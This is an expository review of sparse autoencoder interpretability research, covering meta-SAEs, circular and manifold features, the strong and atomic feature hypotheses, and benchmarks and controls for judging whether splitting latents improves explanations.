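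The meta-SAE explained 55.47 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, far more than expected if the directions had nothing in common. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random meta-latents would explain only about 5 per cent of a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Still, nearly half of the variance is unexplained. If the decoder directions average roughly zero, the unexplained part of a typical direction is about two-thirds as long as the direction itself. That part could matter a great deal, because the capital E is almost the only item in the list of parts that distinguishes Einstein from Max Planck.

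To check the descriptions, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so knowing the general topic would often have been enough. Anyone told "sports", "Ireland" and "starts with R" would pick rugby over Android, without knowing whether GPT-2 represents rugby as a combination of those things.

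Leask and colleagues found more convincing evidence when they trained a smaller SAE, similar in size to the meta-SAE, directly on GPT-2's activations. Many meta-latents closely resembled this SAE's latents. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstructions became only slightly worse. The ordinary SAE had never been fitted to the large dictionary, so the meta-latents are not just a by-product of compressing that dictionary.

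The example of the three colours and three shapes in *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) would lead one to expect composites like these. If the directions for the six separate colours and shapes are linearly independent, each of the nine composites, such as "blue square", is a sum of two of them. But no weighted sum of the composites gives "blue" alone, because each composite adds as much shape as colour. So there is an objective sense in which the six latents are simpler than the nine. The difference in number grows quickly with more properties. Ten properties with three values each need 30 latents if each value has its own, but 59,049 if each combination does.

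### From composite directions to better explanations

Someone could use meta-SAEs to argue against indivisible features as follows:

1. The decoder directions of many latents are approximately sums of a few other directions.
2. People can interpret those other directions, and smaller SAEs find similar ones.
3. So these latents are not atomic in the geometric sense.
4. The network uses the parts separately.
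5. Explanations that refer to the parts are better than explanations that refer only to the whole.

Leask and colleagues support the first three claims, which are enough for their conclusion that simply enlarging an SAE is unlikely to produce canonical units. They say they are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes for each task. But a researcher who wants to replace "Einstein" with its parts in an explanation of GPT-2 also needs the fourth and fifth claims.

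The fourth claim does not follow from the third for the neuron with a threshold of 1.5, because the direction has parts but the network responds only to their total. The same could be true of Android, since the "Californian cities" component may only reflect what people tend to mention alongside Android. If removing that component changed none of the model's predictions about phones or software, it would be part of the direction but not of the mechanism that produces those predictions.

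To test this, a researcher could remove the "German" component from the activation for Einstein, then ask the model for his country of birth and his profession. If the model uses the parts separately, it should get worse at naming the country but not the profession. If it uses only the whole direction, the edit should damage both answers or neither. The reconstruction score and the matching test can't settle this, because neither changes anything inside GPT-2.

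At least one latent contains a part that the model uses. When researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent in Gemma 2, the latent lost its effect on the first letter. But they knew which part to look for, and showing that a model uses the typical meta-latent in the same way would require separate work.

Even if the model uses the parts, the fifth claim depends on the target. Each of the 49,152 latents has four meta-latents, and the average meta-latent is part of about 85 latents. A finding about the "German" component might therefore apply to dozens of people and places, which would clearly help explain how the model handles nationality. But the parts would not help much to explain why the model continues "Einstein's theory of" with "relativity", because Planck was also a famous German scientist and that continuation would be wrong for him. For that target the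 single latent is the better unit, even if each of its parts affects some other answer. Geiger and colleagues treat the usefulness of any decomposition into features as a hypothesis that experiments can falsify, and the hypothesis needs a separate test for each target.

### Features with more than one dimension

If "Einstein" is a composite, its latent is too large to be an atom. A latent can also be too small, capturing only part of a feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) look for multidimensional features that cannot be reduced to one-dimensional ones.

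They define a feature with $d$ dimensions as a function that assigns a list of $d$ numbers to each input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift divides the list into two parts, $a$ and $b$, in one of two ways. It is separable if the parts are statistically independent:

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b).$$

It is a mixture if on a fraction $w$ of inputs $b$ is zero, and those inputs do not overlap with the rest:

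$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b),$$

where $\delta(b)$ puts all the probability at $b = 0$. Engels and colleagues suggest latitude and longitude as a separable feature and breeds of dog as a mixture. Separable features can be split by constituent, and mixtures can be split by case.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest amount of information that $a$ gives about $b$ across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie within a thin band where some coordinate is close to zero.

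The days of the week illustrate both measures. GPT-2 represents them in order around a circle. The circle's two coordinates are not independent, however the circle is rotated, because when one is at its maximum the other must be zero. Seven exact points do strictly meet the definition of a mixture, since a line through two of them contains part of the distribution. But no line contains more than two, so the mixture index for seven equally common days is only about 29 per cent. Seven dog breeds, each with a direction perpendicular to the others, would score 86 per cent, because any one coordinate is zero for six of the seven.

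An SAE tends to break up a circular feature, such as one representing the days of the week. Reconstructing an arbitrary point on the circle from a few axes takes at least two active latents, so the sparsity penalty favors placing many latents around the circle and activating the nearest. The result looks like ordinary feature splitting, with roughly one latent for each day, though the network may be using a single two-dimensional variable. To recover such variables, Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility.

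### Whether models use the circles

GPT-2 has these circles but cannot do calendar arithmetic. On 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", GPT-2 answered 8 correctly, Mistral 7B 31 and Llama 3 8B 29. On 144 similar questions about months, GPT-2 answered 10 correctly, Mistral 7B 125 and Llama 3 8B 143. A model can therefore contain a circle without using it for calendar arithmetic.

Engels and colleagues directly tested whether Mistral and Llama use a circle found in the activation on the token for the day or month. They moved the activation to the circle position of a different day or month and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. When they moved the activation to positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answers suggested that it uses the angle to identify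 the day.

In Mistral's eighth layer, the plane found by grouping SAE latents worked nearly as well as a circle fitted specifically to the task. Editing within the SAE's plane made the model prefer the new answer to the old one by 2.01 logits on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. When both were applied to the sixth layer without refitting, the SAE's plane still produced a preference of 2.32 logits, while the fitted circle produced none. The SAE's plane was therefore more robust than the fitted circle, although no single latent corresponded to it.

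If a model uses only the angle of a point on a circle, the effect of changing one coordinate depends on the other. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and Wednesday is two-sevenths of the way round, at (−0.22, 0.97). Changing the first coordinate to 0.62 does not change Monday's angle, but it moves Wednesday to about 57 degrees, which is closest to Tuesday. An explanation in terms of the two coordinates would have to mention both each time, so it might as well treat the circle as one unit.

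Splitting the circle into seven days is more reasonable, but it loses information. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral, "very early on Monday" lies nearer to Sunday on the circle, and "very late on Monday" nearer to Tuesday. Seven on-or-off latents could not represent those positions.

The interventions are important because the definitions alone would not show that a circle is a unit of computation. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical and give only a degree of reducibility. Correlations in the data can make the results misleading. Suppose a model represents a child's age and height in two directions. The relation between them is curved, so no rotation makes them independent. The pair would count as irreducible even if the model used age only to predict school year and height only to predict clothing size. Latitude and longitude would count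 as reducible, although a model that estimates distances needs both.

Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare or whether their method misses them, and they don't claim that most features are multi-dimensional.

### One curve or ten latents

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) later found a more elaborate case in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to track how many characters the current line already contains.

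Ten latents from a dictionary of 10 million represent this count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Two or three latents are active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, and that six dimensions capture 95 per cent of its variance. They call such a curve a feature manifold, and the position along it gives the count.

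A linear probe predicted the count from the activations with an $R^2$ of 0.985. A probe can read the count fairly accurately from a curve that advances in roughly one direction, even if the model also uses the curve's twists. The high $R^2$ therefore doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction.

Two interventions gave evidence for the curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly harmed the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. In a prompt with 42 characters on the current line, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activation within that subspace with the average activation for other counts, which was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

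They regard the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, and which is simpler depends on what is being described. Listing the curve point by point takes 900 numbers, six coordinates for each of 150 positions. Ten latents in the same six dimensions take 60 numbers, and interpolating between neighbouring latents recovers the curve closely. The latents are therefore a good summary of how the count is stored.

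The curve gives a simpler explanation of what the model does next. To detect the end of a line, the model has to compare the count with the line's width. If the width also took ten latents, a researcher might have to describe the interactions between up to 100 pairs of latents. In geometric terms, an attention head rotates one curve to line up with the other at a certain offset, and responds strongly when the difference between the width and the count falls in a certain range. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the space remaining. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces and interactions in the latent-based account a "complexity tax".

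The geometric description takes a lot of researchers' time and requires them to know which variable the curve represents. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching without the latents and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They found the right variables by looking at latents. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, which repeats the study on open models, also found latents that respond most at a particular position in the line and less on either side. It adds that automatic descriptions of these latents often miss their role in counting. Someone reading these descriptions one at a time might never realize that the latents belong together.

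### The strong feature hypothesis

Circles and curves are hard to reconcile with what Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the strong feature hypothesis. It builds on the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent features as directions. Smith thinks there is good evidence for the weak form of that hypothesis, that many features are directions. The strong form is that networks do nothing but manipulate such directions. Under the strong feature hypothesis, each direction also has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. A large enough catalogue of features would then describe the model completely, and one could check the model's safety by going through the catalogue.

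One of his objections is that there may be no simple concepts for the directions to represent. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and it is unclear whether a network should have one feature for dogs, one for each breed, or both. This objection is stronger against the idea that the world comes divided into basic concepts than against the idea that directions are indivisible, because a network could use one undivided direction for a concept that people can divide.

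A second objection is that the inputs that activate a unit may not reveal its role. A counter in a program's loop has a definite role but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so nobody could identify it that way. Even a latent with a readable description may have different roles in different places. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in relative clauses, although the examples that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested something more specific. A researcher who split or merged such latents based on those examples could choose the wrong grain for the circuit.

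Smith also doubts that a network has to represent everything it knows. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he distinguishes explicit representations from tacit ones, which exist only in how a system behaves. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a search 200 moves deep gave it a better expected result, without any internal variable containing that reason. If language models have tacit knowledge, a catalogue of features will be incomplete however finely the features are split. This objection concerns completeness, so features could still be atomic if it is right.

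In a later review of his own essay, Smith writes that he should have been more confident, and that the most serious problem is a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, one still has to explain how the feature activates in the right cases. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that naming a feature completes the explanation, but less of one for someone who stops at the feature when explaining a single output and treats the feature's activation as something to explain separately. Smith finds it more defensible to claim that directions are the network's main internal format without assuming that people can interpret them, though he doubts this version of the hypothesis too.

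### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend a version of this kind and derive predictions from it. They assume that a network's representation of an input $x$ is exactly

$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

where the columns of $A$ are the atomic directions and $z(x)$ gives their non-negative strengths, at most $K$ of which are above zero. They also assume that no combination of up to $2K$ atoms comes close to cancelling out. This ensures that one can recover the strengths from the representation.

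They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, the atomic dictionary is unique in a fairly strong sense. No other exact dictionary can use fewer active directions at a time, and any smaller one must sometimes use at least twice as many. Any exact dictionary with the same number of directions and the same limit on how many are active at once must be the atomic dictionary.

The nine composites describe every coloured shape with one active direction, while the six atoms need two. This is consistent with the theorem because the example is not "varied enough". The theorem requires every set of $K$ atoms to occur together, with strengths that vary freely. In the example, a blue square always contains "blue" and "square" in equal amounts, and "blue" never occurs with "red". If an input could contain one unit of "blue" and three of "square", no multiple of "blue square" would match it, and the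 composites would lose their advantage. The theorem therefore excludes composites only for data in which the parts vary separately. Text contains many fixed combinations, so an SAE trained on it may still learn composites.

The theorem does not show that atoms exist, and Peng and colleagues say its conclusion is so strong that one could take it as a reason to doubt the assumptions. For a test, they use a second result, the recovery principle. Under this principle, an SAE with too few latents will approximately recover the most common atoms if the researcher chooses the sparsity well, and larger SAEs will recover more of them. They compare this to choosing a small vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement might invent one word for both, but to describe a tree elsewhere they would need a second word to cancel the pavement, so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would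 be more useful.

Three predictions follow. Peng and colleagues tested them on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. They trained the SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Latents in small SAEs reappear in all larger ones | About 70% of latents in SAEs of about 4,000 had matches at all five larger sizes |
| SAEs trained on different texts share latents | 26–59% shared, against at most 15% for principal components |
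| Large SAEs recover both general and specific features | Recovery at every level of three hierarchies was best at about 65,000 or 131,000 latents |

The third and most surprising result is that, in some cases, a general feature became harder to find as the SAE grew and then returned at larger sizes. If that holds for other models, feature splitting may be partly due to dictionaries that are large but not large enough. The result contrasts with the finding that absorption was more common in larger SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The two may be compatible, since absorption also depends on how many latents are active, and the recovery principle applies only when that number is right. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, another version of the work, also reports shared features between SAEs trained on different embedding models.

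Other evidence on uniqueness is less favourable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, trained from different random starting values, shared only 30 per cent of their latents. Peng and colleagues can attribute the differences to rarer atoms that neither SAE had room to recover reliably. This reply is reasonable, but it means instability in a single pair of SAEs is weak evidence against the theory.

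Curves are a harder problem for the theory. If no combination of up to $2K$ atoms can cancel out, then any $2K$ atoms are linearly independent, but a six-dimensional space has at most six linearly independent directions. So when $K$ is four or more, the ten character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku cannot all be atoms unless they differ enough outside the six-dimensional subspace. If they don't, the theory would have to either leave out the count or describe it with fewer atoms, which would probably not correspond to ranges of characters.

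The same latents also weaken the argument that stable features are indivisible. Gurnee and colleagues found them in dictionaries of different sizes, as we would expect of indivisible features under the recovery principle. But the latents cover neighbouring stretches of a single curve, and the model's attention heads operate on the whole curve.

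## Measuring whether a split helps with a given task

To test whether a split helps, researchers can write two explanations of the same behaviour, one using the original unit and one using its parts, and see which does better. The comparison is fair only if both explanations have the same target, model, test inputs and limit on how many units they may use or edit. Researchers compare explanations because nobody has a list of indivisible features to check the split against, and networks may not have such features.

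Most published comparisons score whole dictionaries of different sizes, so a difference in scores can come from splits, from new latents, or from changes in latents that did not split. These comparisons are still the main evidence on which grain suits which task.

### Descriptions and probes

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and scored them in eight ways. To score automated descriptions, they had a language model read passages that activate a latent and describe the latent. The model then received new passages, some that activate the latent and some chosen at random, and used the description to guess which ones activate it.

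These scores generally rose with dictionary size in every design. We would expect this if narrower latents are easier to describe, whether or not the network uses the finer distinctions. The scores also average over many latents, so they don't measure how well the latents explain any particular behaviour.

Sparse probing measures how well a few latents predict a labelled concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Researchers pick the *k* latents whose average activity differs most between examples with and without the concept, and train a linear classifier on those latents alone. Whether a split looks harmful can depend on *k*. Suppose half the test examples have the concept and one latent detects it perfectly. A larger dictionary replaces that latent with three, each of which detects a different third of the cases. With *k* = 3, accuracy stays at 100 per cent. With *k* = 1, it falls to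 67 per cent, because the best single latent misses two-thirds of the positive examples. In practice, Karvonen and colleagues found that probing scores fell within a narrow range and differed little between dictionary sizes.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on 113 classification tasks, including spotting front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For probes on Gemma 2 9B, dictionary size mattered relatively little. Probes did better when they used more latents and when the SAE had more latents active at once.

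They also tested whether latents help with these tasks at all. They simulated a practitioner who has five standard methods, such as logistic regression on the raw activations, and uses whichever does best on validation data. If latents offer something new, adding SAE probes to the list should raise test scores. With SAE probes available, the practitioner chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when data were scarce or the classes were unbalanced.

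A weak baseline can make a split look more helpful than it is. An SAE probe that takes each latent's maximum over the whole prompt beat probes that read only the last token on 19.6 per cent of 60 tasks. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the baseline read the whole prompt too, the share fell to 8.7 per cent. A finer dictionary can therefore beat a coarser one at detecting something and still do worse than a classifier that needs no dictionary. An explanation might still need the latents, because logistic regression returns a single direction and doesn't separate the properties it relies on.

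A latent can also be narrow despite a high probe score. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, where AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. When the text was translated into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent doesn't fire on the French phrase. The latent is a good unit for explaining what the model does with the English phrase, but it captures only part of any concept of living rooms that the model shares across languages.

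Narrow latents sometimes have an advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues used a majority vote of three language models to find labels that were probably wrong in a dataset of sentences marked grammatical or ungrammatical. On the sentences with suspect labels, a single latent from a dictionary of one million classified more accurately than a probe with 128 latents, and that probe was more accurate than logistic regression. A classifier with one latent is probably less able to fit the mistakes in its training labels.

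### Removing one thing and leaving the rest

If a unit captures only one concept, removing the unit should remove that concept and leave others intact. *SAEBench* tests this with spurious correlation removal (SCR). The test starts with a classifier that has learned from biased data to identify people's professions partly by their gender. Researchers set the latents most associated with gender to zero (20 in the main results) and measure how much the classifier improves at identifying professions.

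In most designs, larger dictionaries did worse on this test and had more absorption. The exception was Matryoshka SAEs, which keep general and specific latents together. Their SCR scores generally improved with size, and their absorption got only slightly worse. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting causes the lower scores in other designs. For example, if a large dictionary splits gender across 60 latents, removing 20 will leave much of it in place. But the larger dictionaries still did worse when the test removed other numbers of latents, so the limit of 20 can't be the whole explanation.

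This would be fairly strong evidence against fine grains for concept removal if the test were sound. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked the test on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. When the test removed ten latents, an ideal dictionary with the correct directions and exact activations scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When it removed 50 or more, better dictionaries tended to score worse. Chanin recommends against using SCR. The audit didn't cover the absorption measure, so it doesn't affect the finding that absorption grows with dictionary size.

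Even a sound test can be too noisy to detect small differences. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds to find how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable. The threshold was 0.031 for SCR with ten removals, 0.016 for automated descriptions, and 0.004 for a one-latent probe on the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. Results also vary between training runs. On several measures, a different one of the same four SAE variants scored best in each of three sets of runs. Researchers who train and score only once at each grain may therefore be choosing between grains by chance.

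SCR also tests a classifier, not the language model, so it can't show that the model uses the latents. RAVEL, another test in the suite, runs the model itself. Researchers transfer latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended change succeeds and how well the edit preserves the other answers. Splitting a latent that mixes country with language should raise this score, but splitting a latent for country into two halves with the same effect should not.

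### A yardstick built for the task

None of these scores measures how well a dictionary could do on a task. Makelov and colleagues estimated this for the recipient-naming task with a hand-built dictionary, which they call supervised because they computed it from labelled prompts. To be a useful yardstick, it only has to show that some dictionary with a few readable units can reproduce and control the model's behaviour on this task, even if it doesn't contain the model's true features.

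They compared SAEs with it in three ways:

1. Replace the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, to see whether it is sufficient for the task. Then remove the reconstruction and keep only the remainder, to see whether it is necessary.
2. Change one property of a prompt by editing a few latents.
3. Check whether latents match simple properties of the prompt, and whether editing the matching latents has the expected effect.

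The second test deliberately ignores what people think the latents mean. Let $a_s$ be the activation for the original prompt and $a_t$ the activation for a prompt that differs in one property. The researcher looks for a set $R$ of active latents to remove and a set $A$ to add that solve

$$\min_{R,\,A,\;|R\cup A|\le k}\Big\|\,a_s-\sum_{i\in R}\alpha_i u_i+\sum_{i\in A}\beta_i u_i-a_t\Big\|,$$

where $u_i$ is a latent's direction and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are its strengths on the two prompts. Finding the best sets exactly would take too long, so Makelov and colleagues add and remove latents greedily. They also record how much of the original reconstruction the edit discards, because replacing nearly all of it would prove little about control.

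With the supervised dictionary, each edit removes one vector and adds one. With SAEs trained on the task's own prompts, editing up to six latents could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient. SAEs trained on general web text often required editing 32 or more latents, which sometimes removed almost the whole reconstruction.

This test penalizes a split by case less than SCR does, because it selects latents separately for each prompt. If ten narrow latents each represent the same order of names in different prompts, an edit may need to remove only the one that is active. SCR removes the same latents on every input, so it would have to remove all ten. The two tests can therefore give different results for a split by case even if both work as intended. A researcher who wants to change a single answer should give more weight to this kind of test, while one who wants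 to remove a concept everywhere needs a test like SCR.

Circuit faithfulness for a given number of units is similar to the sufficiency test, but with a limit on how many units the circuit may contain. Dictionary size made no significant difference to this measure for the verb-agreement circuits. However, the measure counts every unit equally, however hard it is to understand, and doesn't account for the connections between units or what the units do outside the task.

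The quality of a supervised dictionary depends on which properties people choose, and Makelov and colleagues found that choice to be crucial. For their task, earlier work had already identified which properties of the prompt GPT-2 uses. There is no comparable benchmark for behaviours that nobody understands yet, although those are the cases where the grain is hardest to choose.

### How the best size varies

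In the *SAEBench* results, the best size depends on the purpose. The largest of the three sizes gave the best reconstructions and the most readable latents, smaller ones had less absorption, and all three scored about the same on probing.

More recent studies have varied dictionary size within one analysis, and in some of them it made little difference. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compares how script, wording, language and meaning affect which latents fire in Gemma 3 27B. Its results were nearly identical with 16,000 and 262,000 latents, the same sixteenfold range as in *SAEBench* but with larger dictionaries. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses latents to generate varied training data. Its downstream scores were stable from 16,384 to 131,072 latents, with small gains that levelled off at 65,536.

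Dictionary size mattered much more in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which tracks the latents that flip after fine-tuning and classes some as collateral, meaning not specific to the task. For a model fine-tuned to call software tools, the collateral share at a deep layer was 42.5 per cent with 16,000 latents, 26.0 per cent with 65,000 and 12.0 per cent with 262,000. The trend was less stable at a shallow layer. The choice of dictionary can therefore greatly change how much of the disruption from fine-tuning appears unrelated to the task.

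An intermediate size can also be best. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of networks that outline structures in medical images, tried three dictionary sizes in the ratio 1:2:4. The smallest had broad latents that were hard to interpret, and the largest had fragmented latents and many that never fired. But the study chose the middle size based on its reconstruction, active latents and interpretability, so the result is weak evidence about which size best explains the network's mistakes.

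Differences in training complicate all comparisons of this kind. According to *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026), doubling the dictionary roughly doubles the number of distinct activations an SAE needs before its reconstructions stop improving, and repeating activations doesn't make up for a lack of new ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of every size on the same amount of data, so their largest SAEs may have been less fully trained than their smallest. That could explain some of the larger SAEs' poor results, though many scores for the 16,000-latent SAEs had come close to their final values after a tenth of the training.

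### Whether a split recurs

If a split reflects something in the network, one might expect it to reappear when researchers retrain the SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

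For SAEs with about 32,000 latents on a small Pythia model, 42 per cent of latents were shared. The 30 per cent figure given earlier for Llama 3 8B comes from the same study, for SAEs with 131,000 latents. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than those that fix the number of active latents.

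Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of matches between runs whether they paired latents one to one or allowed several latents to have the same nearest neighbour. One-to-one pairing therefore doesn't explain most of the disagreement between runs. It could still make splits look unstable, because if one run has a single latent where another has three, at most one of the three can be paired with it.

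The result also depends on what it means for two latents to be the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three definitions. For latents $j$ and $k$ with directions $d$ of length 1 and activations $h$, they are

$$s_{\text{dec}}=d_j\cdot d_k,\qquad \rho_{\text{act}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}},\qquad s_{\text{caus}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j\cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[e_j\cdot e_j]\;\mathbb{E}[e_k\cdot e_k]}},$$

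where $e_j$ is the change in the model's output when a researcher removes latent $j$'s contribution. The first definition compares directions, the second compares when the latents fire, and the third compares what removing them does.

The three similarity measures can disagree completely. Suppose two base64 latents have the same direction, but one fires at odd positions and the other at even positions. Their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. Their causal similarity is also 0, even if they change the model's predictions in exactly the same way, because they never fire on the same input. Any split by case has a causal similarity of 0 for the same reason, so to learn whether the parts have different effects, a researcher has to replace one with another on the same input.

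Suvorikova and colleagues allow a latent to correspond to several others to different degrees. They weight each latent by its average squared activation, as a share of its dictionary's total. They then move the weights of one dictionary onto the other in the way that minimizes a total penalty, which is small for moves between latents that fire together. They also add a second, small penalty that favours spreading the weight out.

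Suppose a latent splits by case into three parts with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of its weight, all with the original direction. If we ignore the rest of the dictionary, the latent's weight goes to the parts in exactly those proportions. Its activation similarity to each part is the square root of that part's share, or 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. A rule requiring a similarity of at least 0.7 would recognise only the first part.

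Suvorikova and colleagues found a similar pattern in two SAEs trained on a very small language model of children's stories. One latent in each SAE responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75 per cent of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76 per cent of the second latent's weight. The first may therefore cover part of what the second covers. They caution that such fractions don't establish that two latents have the same meaning or equal effects on the model's output.

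In larger dictionaries, the weakest latents had about 10 per cent of the total weight but accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the discrepancy between runs. When a latent is split by case, each part has less weight than the original, so a finer dictionary may look less stable partly for this reason.

A split that doesn't recur across training runs can still be useful. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent it was matched with in the other SAE had low similarity to it and responded to something else. If the first latent helps to explain how the model completes legal citations, that explanation holds even though the second SAE lacks the latent. Different runs may also divide a curve at different points. One run might have a latent for 35 to 55 characters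 and another a latent for 40 to 60, and either could be part of a good account of line length. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues describe a comparison in which decoder directions matched poorly overall but better within individual concept manifolds.

Recurrence doesn't make a split useful either. The unexplained latents for the order of two names reappeared with new starting values and new prompts. Latents can also match because of how the SAEs were trained. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same random seed. They think this probably contributed to an earlier finding that latents match across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

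### A random split as a control

More parts can improve a score even if the parts are arbitrary. One way to detect this is to randomly divide the original unit's inputs into the same number of parts and score those too. The following example uses invented numbers.

A latent for numbers fires on 3,000 held-out tokens, 1,000 each in dates, percentages and prices. A larger dictionary has a separate latent for each kind of number. The control assigns each token to one of three groups at random. The target is how strongly the model prefers a month name to another digit as the next token. This preference averages 3 logits after numbers in dates and 0 after the others. Its variance is 2 within each kind and 4 overall, so the kind of number explains half the variance.

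For the intervention, the researcher disables one unit to reduce the preference for month names. That unit is the whole latent in the first case, the dates latent in the second, and one of the random thirds in the last. The description score assumes that the judge applies each description perfectly, that half the test passages activate the unit, and that the other half are chosen at random, with one in ten of them containing a number.

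| Score | Original latent | Dates, percentages and prices | Random thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Accuracy of automated description | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Held-out variance explained | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Average fall in month preference on date tokens | 2.0 logits | 2.0 logits | 0.67 logits |
| Other tokens disturbed | 2,000 | 0 | 667 |

Each random third has a third of the original latent's side effects and a third of its intended effect, so the ratio of intended to unintended effects is unchanged. The last row shows only the side effects, so on its own it would make the random split look like a clear improvement. The dates latent keeps the full intended effect and has no side effects. The random split barely changes the description score, because most of the other passages contain no numbers, so a judge who expects a random third to fire on every number is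 rarely wrong.

The researcher should also measure the fit on held-out data. If they estimated each group's average preference from only 21 tokens and measured the fit on those same tokens, the random thirds would appear to explain 10 per cent of the variance on average, although they predict nothing about new tokens. Repeating the random split a few hundred times would show how large a score arises by chance, and the three real latents should score higher than nearly all of the random splits.

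If the target is whether a digit follows, and the three latents have the same effect on it, they should do no better than the random thirds. In that case, the researcher should keep the original latent for that target, however readable the three descriptions are. For month names, the three latents clearly beat the control, and a rule based on description length can help decide whether the improvement is worth two extra units.

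Random thirds are an easy control to beat, because they don't correspond to any structure in the activations. A stricter control would divide the same inputs along arbitrary directions in activation space, keeping the groups equal in size and average strength. These groups would capture some real structure by chance. If the dates latent didn't beat them, its advantage over random thirds might come only from grouping similar activations.

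Some tests seem to need a control with random directions more than others. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with encoders or decoders frozen at random values scored only 3 to 8 per cent below fully trained ones on probing with five latents. A finer dictionary's success on that test is therefore weak evidence that it has found better units. In the editing test for the recipient-naming task, by contrast, task-specific SAEs became much worse at changing the model's answers when Makelov and colleagues froze the decoder directions at random. These SAEs, otherwise trained on the task's prompts, still gave about as much control as SAEs with directions learned from general web text.
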